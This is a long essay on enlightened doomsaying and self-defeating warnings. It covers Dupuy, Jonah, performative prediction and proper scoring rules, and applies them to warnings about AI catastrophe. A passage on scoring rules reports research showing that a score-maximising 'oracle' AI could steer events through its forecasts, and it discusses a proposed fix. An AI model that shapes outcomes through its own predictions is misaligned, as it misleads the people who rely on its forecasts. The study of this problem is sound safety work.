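# Enlightened doomsaying and self-defeating warnings about AI catastrophe

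## Why a successful warning can look false

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy set out enlightened doomsaying (*catastrophisme éclairé*), a method of warning about catastrophes, in a 2002 book. The speaker announces the catastrophe as part of a fixed future, so that people will act and avert it. On his Stanford University profile page, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, he describes his aim as a third position between fatalism and complacency, and lists nuclear war, climate change and runaway technologies among the dangers he has in mind.

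People who warn about artificial intelligence face the problem his method addresses. Suppose researchers warn that advanced AI systems could escape human control and kill most of humanity. Governments believe them, ban the riskiest kinds of development and pay for years of safety work. Twenty years later, nobody has died. The ban has cost a great deal of money, and its opponents point out that the disaster never came. The researchers look like cranks, but the outcome would be the same whether they were wrong or their warning prevented the disaster.

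In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. One of his critics gave him an example by citing the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated predictions of a disaster that did not happen. It did not happen partly because governments cut ozone-destroying chemicals under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Successful prevention removes the visible evidence that it was needed, an effect also called the prevention paradox.

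### Jonah at Nineveh

The Hebrew Bible contains an old story of a prophet embarrassed by his own success. In the modern translation given in Posen Library's *Jonah*, God orders Jonah to proclaim judgement on the city of Nineveh. Jonah flees by ship but eventually obeys, and tells the city, "Forty days more, and Nineveh shall be overthrown!" He attaches no condition to the warning. The Ninevites believe him and fast, and their king hopes that God might relent. God does relent, and Jonah is so angry that he asks to die. He then sits outside the walls to see what will happen to the city.

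In the Bible, Jonah says he ran away because he knew God was merciful. Later Jewish commentators wrote that he feared for his reputation. In Posen Library's *The Midrash on Jonah*, a collection compiled no earlier than the eighth century, God had already sent Jonah to announce the destruction of Jerusalem. The people repented, God spared them, and they called Jonah a false prophet. He flees the mission to Nineveh because he expects other nations to call him one too. Deuteronomy says that if a prophet's word does not come true, God did not speak it, so a prophet whose warning prevents the disaster would be judged false.

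Whether Jonah's prophecy was false depends on how one interprets it. The king of Nineveh evidently took it as a threat that God could withdraw. According to the Posen Library, one possible lesson of the book is that a prophet's job is to bring about repentance, not to predict the future. On this reading, the prophecy implied "unless you repent", so the city's survival after it repented did not contradict it.

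The Victorian logician John Venn took the sentence at face value, and thought it exposed a limit on any science of human behaviour. In *Statistics as Applied to Human Action*, he observed that publishing the Nautical Almanac has no effect on the planets, whereas publishing a prediction about people gives them a new motive. The difficulty arises when the people concerned hear the prediction. A forecaster could foresee their behaviour, and even tell a third party, without creating it. Jonah announces destruction, so the Ninevites repent and escape. Had he announced their repentance and escape, they might never have repented. In that case, neither flat prediction would have come true, however good his foresight. Venn thought Jonah could avoid this only by making a conditional statement that covered both outcomes.

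In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the German philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology had given people a duty to protect the future existence of humanity. Dupuy's *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* quotes Jonas's defence of those who warn. Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom in order to avert it, and that it would be the height of injustice to mock the alarmists later because things turned out well: "To have been wrong may have been their merit." Dupuy calls a family of such paradoxes "Jonah", and he explains in a passage that appears in Patheos' *The Jonah Paradox* that the name refers to both the prophet Jonah and Hans Jonas.

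The "may" in Jonas's sentence is important. As Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, Jonas also made it a practical rule to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss, because the stakes are so high and our predictive knowledge is so poor. Anyone who follows that rule will sometimes raise a false alarm, warning of a danger that would not have materialised even if nobody had acted. Jonas would accept false alarms for the sake of caution. But every alarmist whose catastrophe failed to arrive can use his defence, including those who were simply mistaken, so it cannot show that any particular alarmist was right.

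### Warnings and predictions

Dupuy's favourite illustration of the difference between warning and predicting is Bison Futé ("wily bison"), the French state's road-traffic information service, which tells holidaymakers when to expect the worst jams. According to Dupuy, in *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), the service announces what traffic would be if drivers kept to their planned day, hour and route, not what it will be. If it warns of long jams on a Saturday in August, a third of the drivers leave on Friday instead, and the roads are clear on Saturday, Bison Futé has not made a mistake. Dupuy finds nothing logically or metaphysically puzzling in the case.

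Bison Futé's announcements can be called conditional warnings because they describe what will happen if people do not respond in a certain way. An unconditional forecast describes what will happen, all things considered, including how people respond. The wording does not always show which one the speaker means. Dupuy remarks that radio reports about rush-hour traffic are obviously meant to keep drivers off the busiest roads, though this aim goes unacknowledged. An announcer who predicts heavy traffic on Saturday leaves out the condition and trusts listeners to supply it, as the king of Nineveh did.

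In some fields, experts can hardly give an unconditional forecast. Dupuy cites the old estimate that the world would warm by two to six degrees Celsius by the end of this century. He says about half of that spread came from uncertainty about what people would do to cut emissions. Climate scientists therefore publish a separate conditional projection for each of several emissions paths. A reader who wants to know how warm it will actually be has to guess what governments will do.

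A prophet, as Dupuy uses the word, claims to announce the one future that there is going to be. A prophet of doom who also wants to prevent the doom therefore has to proclaim in public a future that the proclamation will prevent. Dupuy concludes from Jonas that an effective prophet of doom must be a false prophet. For Dupuy, someone who warns in the manner of Bison Futé avoids this problem only by giving up prophecy.

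### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sociologists have studied the effect of forecasts on events since the 1930s, but mostly forecasts that make themselves true. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton named these self-fulfilling prophecies. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a sound institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of the next day the rumour is true. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which makes the false conception come true. He mentioned its counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. Such a prophecy changes people's behaviour so much that events fail to bear it out. He called this type important but did not consider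 it there. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, noted that the suicidal prophecy had attracted little attention and left it out for lack of space.

For warnings about uncertain dangers, it helps to loosen Merton's definitions a little. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. The forecast need not have been false to begin with, and publishing it need not settle whether the event happens. If experts announce a 30 per cent chance of a pandemic, and the vaccination campaign that follows cuts the chance to 5 per cent, their forecast was self-defeating even if the pandemic comes anyway. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how, in such cases, announcing a high chance lowers the real chance and announcing a low one raises it, so each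 published forecast changes the chance the forecaster is trying to estimate.

Merton's bank also helps to explain the mockery. Biggs argues that a true self-fulfilling prophecy needs a misunderstanding as well as a chain of causes. The depositors' belief ruins the bank, but they conclude that the bank was unsound all along. Merton made a similar point about the prophet, who will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. A similar misunderstanding occurs when a warning is self-defeating. Experts announce a danger, people act, and the danger recedes because they acted. Later observers then conclude that there was never any danger, and the experts lose credit they deserve.

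The same warning can help cause what it predicts or help prevent it. In one of Merton's other examples, the leaders of two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side arms itself against the other, and the stockpiles help produce the war. But a forecast of war has also led people to negotiate. The effect depends on who hears the forecast and what they think they can still do about it.

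### What the warnings about AI claim

People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually mean human extinction or something close to it, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future. The causes they describe include AI systems that outmatch people and pursue goals their makers never intended, and people using AI to make weapons such as engineered pathogens.

The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were building the technology. In October 2025 the Future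 of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, went further with its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, again including Hinton and Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support.

The 2023 sentence gives no probability or date, and the 2025 statement demands a policy and sets terms for lifting it, so signing either text did not amount to predicting that AI will kill everyone. Decades without a catastrophe would contradict neither text, and in this respect the signatories were more careful than Jonah. This may not protect them much, because newspapers and opponents tend to reduce such texts to "experts say AI will end the world", and the public will judge the warners by the version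 it remembers. Leaving out a date also makes it harder to tell when the threat has passed. The Ninevites could know after forty days, but a quiet decade with AI may mean that precautions worked, that the danger was imaginary, or that it has yet to arrive.

### Truth, motivation and evidence

The complaint that a warning "turned out to be wrong" combines three separate difficulties. One is whether a warning that people heeded can have been true. A conditional warning clearly can, since it concerned what would happen if nobody acted, and people did act. On the ordinary view of time, several futures are open at any moment, so a prevented catastrophe remains something that could have happened. But if people hear an unconditional forecast and prevent the event, the forecast was false, unless the forecaster had already allowed for their reaction.

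Copying Bison Futé would keep a warning true, but Dupuy also wants to know which wording makes people act. He thinks people can know that a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it, whereas advocates of precaution often assume that people fail to act because they are not sure enough of the facts. He cites Primo Levi, who tried to explain why many European Jews refused until the very end to believe in the extermination camps, and who quoted an old German adage that things that are not morally possible cannot exist. A carefully hedged conditional may do little against that kind of disbelief, so Dupuy wants to present the catastrophe as something already real. He also sees a danger in making it seem certain. In his 2020 essay, he quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who wrote just after the Second World War that people who are certain of war help to bring it on, while people who are certain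 of peace grow careless and drift into war. Dupuy argues here from history, literature and philosophy, and it would take experiments and surveys to find out how real audiences respond to different wordings.

The remaining difficulty is telling afterwards whether the danger was real. A conditional warning can be true and still leave no evidence that it was, because the event it described did not happen. Bison Futé's staff can check their warnings because they cover many Saturdays and many roads, and they can compare the cases where drivers followed the advice with those where drivers ignored it. Nobody can compare a world that restricted AI with an otherwise identical world that did not. Such a question can stay open for a long time even when the fault is fairly well understood, as shown by the dispute over the Y2K computer bug, which programmers spent years repairing before an uneventful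 1 January 2000.

People give praise and blame based on what they can see. Marginal Revolution gives the example of the captain of the *Titanic*, whom everyone blames for hitting the iceberg but who would have earned little credit for steering around it. Tabarrok thinks politicians have learned that they are rewarded for dealing with emergencies rather than avoiding them. He quotes Britain's official Covid inquiry, which found that pandemic planners had concentrated on coping with the impact of a disease rather than stopping its spread. A captain who avoids an iceberg can still point to it as evidence of the danger. Whether those who warn about AI will have comparable evidence depends on what traces the danger leaves when people avoid it.

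## When a public forecast can stay true after people react to it

Venn considered two flat predictions Jonah could make, that Nineveh would be destroyed or that it would escape, and thought neither would have come true. A modern forecaster can also announce a probability. There may be some probability of destruction between 0 and 100% that is still correct after the Ninevites have heard it and decided how much to repent.

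The forecaster announces a probability p of catastrophe. Once people have heard her and responded, the real probability is f(p). The reaction function f depends on who listens, how much they believe her, what they do about it and how well that works. Her announcement is correct if f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point of f.

Suppose that when a forecaster announces a risk p, the real risk becomes f(p) = 0.40 − 0.60p. If she announces no risk, nobody takes precautions and the real risk is 40 per cent. Each extra ten points of announced risk lowers the real risk by six points, until it reaches zero at an announcement of two-thirds and stays there for higher announcements. A researcher who works out that the risk is 40 per cent on present trends, and says so, will be wrong, because people react and the risk falls to 16 per cent. If she corrects her figure to 16 per cent,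 people relax and the risk climbs to 30.4 per cent. Solving p = 0.40 − 0.60p gives 25 per cent, the only announcement that stays correct after people react.

| Announced risk | Real risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 16% | 30.4% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 4% |

The bottom row is awkward for anyone who thinks forecasters should just tell the truth. A forecast of 60 per cent is wildly inaccurate but leaves people facing a risk of 4 per cent, while an accurate forecast of 25 per cent leaves them facing a risk six times as high. A forecaster who cared only about preventing the catastrophe would therefore exaggerate, at least for as long as people went on believing her.

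### The argument of 1954

Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. His reason, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), was much the same as Venn's. He thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the outcome.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered him in *The Predictability of Social Events*, which dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon did so the same year in a paper on elections. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a forecaster could predict correctly in private, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. They concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes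 the outcome jump.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the reason with a pencil drawing of f in a square. The announced probability runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the real probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, so the forecast is correct wherever the graph of f touches that diagonal. The graph starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. A pencil that draws the graph without leaving the paper or the square must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere. In calculus terms, f(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, by the intermediate value theorem. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of many quantities at once.

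Simon considered published election forecasts. A forecast shifts the result because some voters move toward whoever is ahead (the bandwagon effect) and others toward whoever is behind (the underdog effect). A pollster who knew the strength of both effects could still publish a figure that matched the final count. Votes come in whole numbers, so the graph climbs in tiny steps, but this hardly matters in an electorate of millions.

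When f(p) = 0.40 − 0.60p, the forecaster can approach a forecast that stays true by repeatedly correcting it for her audience's reaction. She goes from 40 to 16, 30.4, 21.8 and 26.9 per cent, and each figure is three-fifths as far from 25 as the one before. The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem depended on such a convergent sequence. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this was a tempting mistake.

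If people react more strongly to the forecast, a forecaster may never reach the correct one by repeatedly correcting her last mistake. With f(p) = 0.65 − 1.60p, again with a floor at zero, the correct announcement is still 25 per cent. But a forecaster who starts by announcing 40 per cent finds that the real risk is 1 per cent. When she announces 1 per cent, the risk rises to 63.4 per cent. When she announces 63.4 per cent, it drops to zero, and from then on her forecasts alternate between 0 and 65 per cent for ever. She could find the correct forecast by solving p = f(p) if she knew f.

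Jordan (1980) later narrowed the guarantee in *On the predictability of economic events*, which studied a whole economy of markets under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data. Dupuy borrows the idea of a fixed point to describe a future that still comes about after people react to its announcement, though he isn't seeking an accurate percentage.

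### Governments that act at a threshold

The pencil argument fails if the reaction comes in jumps, as political reactions often do, since a government either passes a law or doesn't. Suppose a government acts only if forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent or more, and that the risk is 40 per cent without action and 5 per cent with it. If the forecaster announces a figure below 20 per cent, the government does nothing and the risk is 40 per cent, so her forecast is too low. If she announces 20 per cent or more, the government acts and the risk is 5 per cent, so her forecast is too high. No announcement is correct, because the graph jumps over the diagonal when it drops from 40 per cent to 5.

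Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call this the prophet's dilemma and give a stylised Covid example. Policy makers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large wave exceeds one half. Distancing prevents the wave, which otherwise comes, so any probability the forecaster announces is wrong. They propose forecasting the outcome separately for each response. For the catastrophe, the forecaster would announce "40 per cent without action, 5 per cent with it". Both figures stay correct whatever the government decides, and the government can compare them to see how much its decision matters, which it could not do with a single number.

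The pair works only if the announcement affects the outcome solely through the action it names. If the warning also scares companies into working more carefully while the government does nothing, the risk without government action is no longer 40 per cent. The forecaster would then also have to state what the companies do, along with anyone else who might react. Boeken and colleagues prove that this requirement is general. A forecaster who knows only which things influence which can be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists only if the stated conditions block every path from her announcement to the outcome. They also mention a remedy some Covid forecasters used, predicting only over short periods, before new health measures could make much difference, but this doesn't help someone warning about a danger that may be years away.

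The threshold case deserves some concern because thresholds are common in administration. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed cut-off. A reader who commented on the essay by Unfolding Atlas, however, thought threshold cases pathological and compared them to predicting the half-marathon time of a friend who is determined to prove you wrong.

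A better reason for calm is that forecasters rarely know exactly where the threshold lies. Suppose the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30 per cent. The chance of action then rises smoothly as the announced figure rises through that range, so from the forecaster's point of view the reaction function is continuous again and has a fixed point. The correct announcement is about 21 per cent, at which the government has about a 55 per cent chance of acting. But the risk people actually face is 5 per cent if the government acts and 40 per cent if it doesn't, and a minister who hears "21 per cent" cannot work out either number from it.

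### Performative prediction

Economists absorbed the 1954 papers, but according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, machine-learning theorists kept assuming until recently that a model's predictions don't change the world. This was untrue of many models in use. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In 2020 Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out a theory of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data on which people will later judge it.

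Engineers usually handle changing data by retraining the model, much as the forecaster corrects her last mistake. The 2020 theory gives conditions under which retraining settles down. Roughly, the data's response to the model must be weak enough relative to how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from its best setting. For a single announced probability judged by squared error, this depends on the slope of the reaction function. Retraining settles down if the slope is 0.6 in absolute value, but at 1.6 the forecasts can swing between extremes.

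The theory also has two definitions of a good model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best available model for the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because nothing the model's owners observe will give them a reason to change it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model, had it been used instead, would have had a smaller error on the data resulting from its own use. The two can differ because a model can reduce its error either by fitting the world as it currently is or by steering the world into a state that is easier to predict.

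In 2025 Perdomo gave a stronger answer to the 1954 question. However abruptly people react, a forecaster who may choose her announcements partly at random can always find calibrated predictions, which match the frequency of events on average. For the government that acts at 20 per cent, she could announce just under 20 per cent three times out of seven and exactly 20 per cent the other four. Her average announcement is then about 20 per cent. The average risk is three-sevenths of 40 per cent plus four-sevenths of 5 per cent, which is also 20 per cent.

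Her forecasts match the average, but each one is wrong. Whenever she says "a shade under 20" the risk is really 40, and whenever she says "20" it is really 5. Perdomo's guarantee covers only tests that change smoothly with the announced figure. Such tests treat 19.99 and 20 as nearly the same, so the two errors cancel. His method also finds the right mixture by trial and error over many rounds, and its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. A school district that makes thousands of predictions a year could reasonably use this method, but using it for a catastrophe that could happen once would mean deciding at random whether to alert the government.

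Perdomo argues that calibration is not enough. In his example, the real probability of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecaster says 50 per cent or less, and one point lower if she says more, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who mixes 50 per cent with a figure just above it is calibrated, but the event then happens about half the time and her forecasts give no useful information. If she had announced zero, the event would have happened only 1 per cent of the time, and her squared error would have averaged 0.01 instead of 0.25.

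### Paying forecasters for accuracy

The possibility of steering matters a great deal if somebody rewards the forecaster for accuracy. The usual method is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives her the best expected score for reporting what she believes, provided her forecast cannot affect the event. The best known, the Brier score, counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and penalises her by the squared difference between that number and her announced probability.

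When a forecast can affect the outcome, the accurate announcement usually doesn't get the best expected score. With f(p) = 0.40 − 0.60p, the expected penalty is the squared gap between the announced and the real probability, (p − f(p))², plus f(p)(1 − f(p)), which measures how unpredictable the event is. This second part is greatest for an even chance and zero when the outcome is certain. At the correct announcement of 25 per cent, the gap is zero and the total penalty is 0.1875. If the forecaster instead announces about 32 per cent, the real risk falls to about 21 per cent. The eleven-point gap adds 0.012 to her penalty, but the catastrophe is now less likely and so easier to predict, which lowers the penalty by more than that. Her total is about 0.177, the lowest she can get. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post, likewise noted that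 a forecaster gains points both for accuracy and for making the outcome more predictable.

In this case the score rewards a stronger warning, which happens to protect people. It can also reward a weaker one. Suppose the danger is so great that f(p) = 0.90 − 0.20p, for which the correct announcement is 75 per cent. Catastrophe is now the likelier outcome, so the forecaster scores better if it becomes likelier still. She gets her best score by understating the danger at about 71 per cent, which raises the real risk slightly, to about 76 per cent.

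Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that changing the scoring rule does not solve this problem in general. For any strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report scores best when the forecast does not affect the outcome), there is a reaction function with a single fixed point under which some other report scores better than that point. Such cases are not unusual. Under fairly mild assumptions, if a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, the probability that the best-scoring report is a fixed point strictly between the extremes is zero.

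They found a partial fix for events with two possible outcomes. If the forecast's influence on events has a known limit, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the forecaster's best report as close to the truth as one likes. But the stakes become extremely uneven. Such a rule might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to the truth.

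Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors might be. They used forecasts over five outcomes, scored with the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions, of which 948 ran to completion. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities. For comparison, two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are about 1.4 apart. The simulations are simplified, and real reactions may be weaker or stronger.

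They became interested in the subject through AI safety. Some researchers have proposed building "oracle" AI systems that only answer questions and make predictions, because these might be safer than systems that act. But an oracle trained to maximise its score could learn to steer events through its forecasts. The paper proposes a different training objective, which holds the real probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast towards them. The world then reacts to the new forecast, and the process repeats. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, and the system has no incentive to prefer one fixed point to another. The same is approximately true of a prediction market in which each trader is too small to move the price much.

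Conditional forecasts avoid the prophet's dilemma, but only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecaster who finds jams on Route A hard to predict. If she falsely announces a terrible jam there, everyone takes Route B, where she can forecast accurately, and nobody finds out that she lied about Route A. The pair of forecasts for the government would have the same problem. Once the government acts, only the forecast of a 5 per cent risk with action can be tested. A forecaster who had put the risk without action at 90 per cent instead of 40 would get the same score.

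Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot in general guarantee correct conditional forecasts, and they propose two fixes. The first rewards the forecaster for how well things turn out for the person who acted on her advice, with a small bonus for accuracy. This gives her no reason to frighten or lull that person into the wrong choice, but it doesn't force her to be truthful about the option that nobody took. The second scores her on how far her forecasts were from the real frequencies, estimated from repeated outcomes, so that she gains nothing by making events easier to predict. Their formula for yes-or-no events needs at least two observed outcomes for every response that occurs, so it can't be used for human extinction, which nobody could observe twice.

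### The unknown reaction to warnings about AI

All of these results take the reaction function as given or assume that the forecaster can learn it from experience, but nobody knows it for AI. To announce the correct probability of an AI catastrophe, a forecaster would need to know how governments, companies and the public would respond to each figure she might name, and how much each response would reduce the danger. She would also need to allow for other experts announcing different figures at the same time.

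Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes a similar complaint about the 1954 papers. To calculate the correct announcement, the forecaster has to know the whole model, including how far people will believe her, so the correct figure may exist without anyone ever finding it. If she understands the technology perfectly but people respond half as strongly as she expects, the reaction function is 0.40 − 0.30p instead of 0.40 − 0.60p, and the correct announcement is about 31 per cent instead of 25. If she announces 25 per cent, the real risk is 32.5 per cent.

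Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for hope in some situations. He divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Where there are enough hermits, forecasters who could have made a correct private forecast can also make a correct public one, even if they don't know how far people believe them. This too depends on repetition, because it happens through people revising their expectations after each error. Where nearly everyone is a tracker, expectations are self-fulfilling, and making a correct forecast depends mainly on whether people believe the forecaster. A government that would restrain its AI companies only if rival governments did the same is a tracker.

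Tracking behaviour also allows several forecasts to be correct. When a higher announcement always lowers the real risk, the graph of f slopes downwards and can meet the diagonal only once. If a higher announcement raises the risk over part of the range, the graph may meet the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. With the reaction function they chose, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all correct. The 60 per cent forecast is unstable. If the newspaper starts slightly below 60 and keeps correcting itself, its forecasts drift down to 10, and if it starts slightly above, they drift up to 90. The Brier score gives no reason to prefer 10 or 90, since accurate forecasts of either have the same expected penalty of 0.09, although the bank will probably survive in the first case and fail in the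 second.

Warnings about AI might have a reaction function of this kind. A government told that AI could be powerful enough to destroy humanity may restrain it, or may decide that it must build it before anyone else does. If the second reaction is strong enough at some levels of alarm, a low forecast and a high forecast could both be accurate once published. A forecaster could not choose between them by studying the evidence more carefully, because publishing either one would help make it true.

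## Dupuy's proposal to treat the catastrophe as a fixed future

When several forecasts would each come true if people heard them, the forecaster has some power to choose the future. Dupuy wants the prophet of doom to use that power deliberately, by announcing a future in which people escape the catastrophe and which they will bring about because he announced it. But the prophet also has to make them believe in the catastrophe, or they will do nothing to escape it. Dupuy worked on this problem for about twenty years, and his answer changed during that time.

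### Why people don't believe in a merely possible catastrophe

In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a 2005 conference paper, Dupuy uses the example of the philosopher Henri Bergson to illustrate the gap between knowing and believing. Before the First World War, Bergson thought of war with Germany as both probable and impossible. When Germany declared war on France in August 1914, he was shocked, but also amazed at how easily the idea had become a fact. Dupuy also cites an English researcher who found that communities tend to recognise a risk only to the extent that they think it has a solution.

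Dupuy blames people's failure to act against catastrophes on the ordinary conception of time, in which the future branches. A catastrophe is then one possible future among others, and it isn't real until it happens. Dupuy argues in *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023) that if a catastrophe is merely possible, its non-occurrence is equally possible, and people have too little motive to act.

This can't be the whole explanation. "Equally possible" does not mean equally likely, and people pay every year to insure houses that will probably never burn down. But they have seen other houses burn, so Dupuy's argument is more convincing for unprecedented catastrophes, which people tend to regard as impossible until they happen.

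### Noah mourns tomorrow's dead

Dupuy's model of a better warning comes from Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had studied alongside Hans Jonas. Anders retold the story of the flood in a 1972 book about nuclear weapons, and Dupuy quotes his version at length. Noah is tired of announcing a catastrophe that nobody takes seriously. One day he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only to a man mourning a child or his wife, and walks into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah answers that many people have died and that his listeners are the dead. When they ask when it happened, he says it happened tomorrow. He explains that the day after tomorrow, the flood will be something that has been and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn tomorrow's dead today. He then goes home to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and says, "Let me help you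 build an ark, so that it may become false."

Noah gets his listeners' attention by changing tense. Simmons (2016) explains in *Reasoning the Disaster* that an ordinary prediction places an event in the future, whereas the future perfect ("will have happened") describes it as already past from a still later time. Guggenberger (2017) says in *Enlightened Doomsaying* that people looking back from that later time will inevitably ask what they could have done to prevent the event.

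But the carpenter's offer is puzzling, because if the deaths are already part of the future, nobody can prevent them. *MAD Made World*, an essay on nuclear strategy that the editors of the journal Inference adapted from Dupuy's French, describes the offer as moving precisely because it may be incoherent. Dupuy wants to avert catastrophes such as nuclear war altogether, so he cannot solve the puzzle by saying that the flood still comes as Noah foretold and the ark only makes false his claim that his listeners are dead.

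### Time as a loop

Dupuy's remedy is projected time, in which people treat the future as fixed and react to it, and their reactions produce that same future. Chou (2009), in *The Problem of Evil in Literature, Film, and Philosophy*, recorded the slides Dupuy used to explain the idea to a Stanford class. The slides show projected time alongside branching time, which Dupuy calls "occurring time".

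| | Branching time | Projected time |
|---|---|---|
| The future | Open | Fixed |
| The past | Fixed | Open |
| An event that never happens | Could have happened | Was impossible |
| The announced future | Need not match what happens | Must match what happens |

Dupuy treats the past as open in the sense that it depends counterfactually on the present: a different present would require a different past. He does not mean that anyone can change what has already happened, because he distinguishes this dependence from causation. Shores (2022) gives an example in *Diabolical Diagramming*, a careful reconstruction of Dupuy's theory. Shores is writing in Ankara. If he were in New York at this moment, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago. His past location therefore depends counterfactually on his present one, although his present location did not cause it.

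In projected time, people reason about the future as Shores reasons about New York. They take the future as settled, whatever they do, and conclude that if things were different now, the past would have had to be different too. Dupuy illustrates this with the story of Oedipus, who kills his father and marries his mother despite everyone's efforts to escape the prophecy. Yet people's actions still cause the future, so the future they expect must be a fixed point, meaning that their reactions to it produce it. Inference states this condition negatively, saying that the future must not give rise to a past that prevents it.

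Projected time has no events that could have happened but didn't, so nobody can prevent anything in it. Jonas's defence of the alarmists therefore makes sense only in branching time.

Dupuy recommends projected time because it is useful. In a 2013 lecture quoted by Shores, he asked only that a metaphysics be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. He compares his choice to the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that one might prefer a non-Euclidean geometry because it is more convenient. He also thinks people already use projected time without noticing. His 2005 paper gives the example of forecasts of elections, inflation and growth. People plan around these as if they were facts, though everyone knows they describe a future we create.

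### The prophet's ruse and the five-year plan

Dupuy's 2020 essay describes two ways of fixing a future. One is a trick by a lone prophet. The biblical prophet is famous and people believe him, so he has to allow for the effect of his words. He claims to pass on a message about a future that nobody can alter, but he has worked out how his listeners will react and chosen a future that their reaction will bring about. The trick works best if they don't know they are part of it. When the future arrives as announced, and it is a good one, nobody suspects him.

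This is easy enough for a prophet of good news, but a prophet of doom must use a self-fulfilling prophecy to solve a problem that by its nature produces self-defeating ones.

The other way needs no deception, because a group acts as its own prophet. Dupuy's example is French economic planning as conceived by Pierre Massé, one of its leading officials. The economist Roger Guesnerie described its aim as producing an image of the future optimistic enough to be desirable and credible enough to prompt the actions that would make it real. Suppose the plan projects that the country will need a third more steel in five years. Steelmakers build new mills, carmakers count on the steel and expand their factories, and demand rises as projected. Everyone involved knows that the figure depends on what they all do, but each company treats it as fixed in its own decisions.

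For Dupuy, predicting the future is then the same as choosing it as a goal. The group can't choose just any future, because the one it announces must still come about after people react to the announcement. Without that condition, he says, the group could choose any utopia.

The planners have an advantage over the prophet because a plan still works after everyone understands how it works. Dupuy has explained the prophet's trick in print, so anyone who has read him could expose a prophet who tried it.

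### What deters people from a catastrophe that never comes

In his 2005 paper, Dupuy tries reversing Guesnerie's formula, so that the group seeks an image of the future catastrophic enough to repel people and credible enough to make them block it. He sees at once that this refutes itself. When an economic plan succeeds, the growth it announced takes place, but a plan based on catastrophe succeeds only if the catastrophe never happens. By the rules of projected time, the catastrophe was then never in the fixed future and was impossible all along. People had nothing to fear, so it is hard to see what deterred them.

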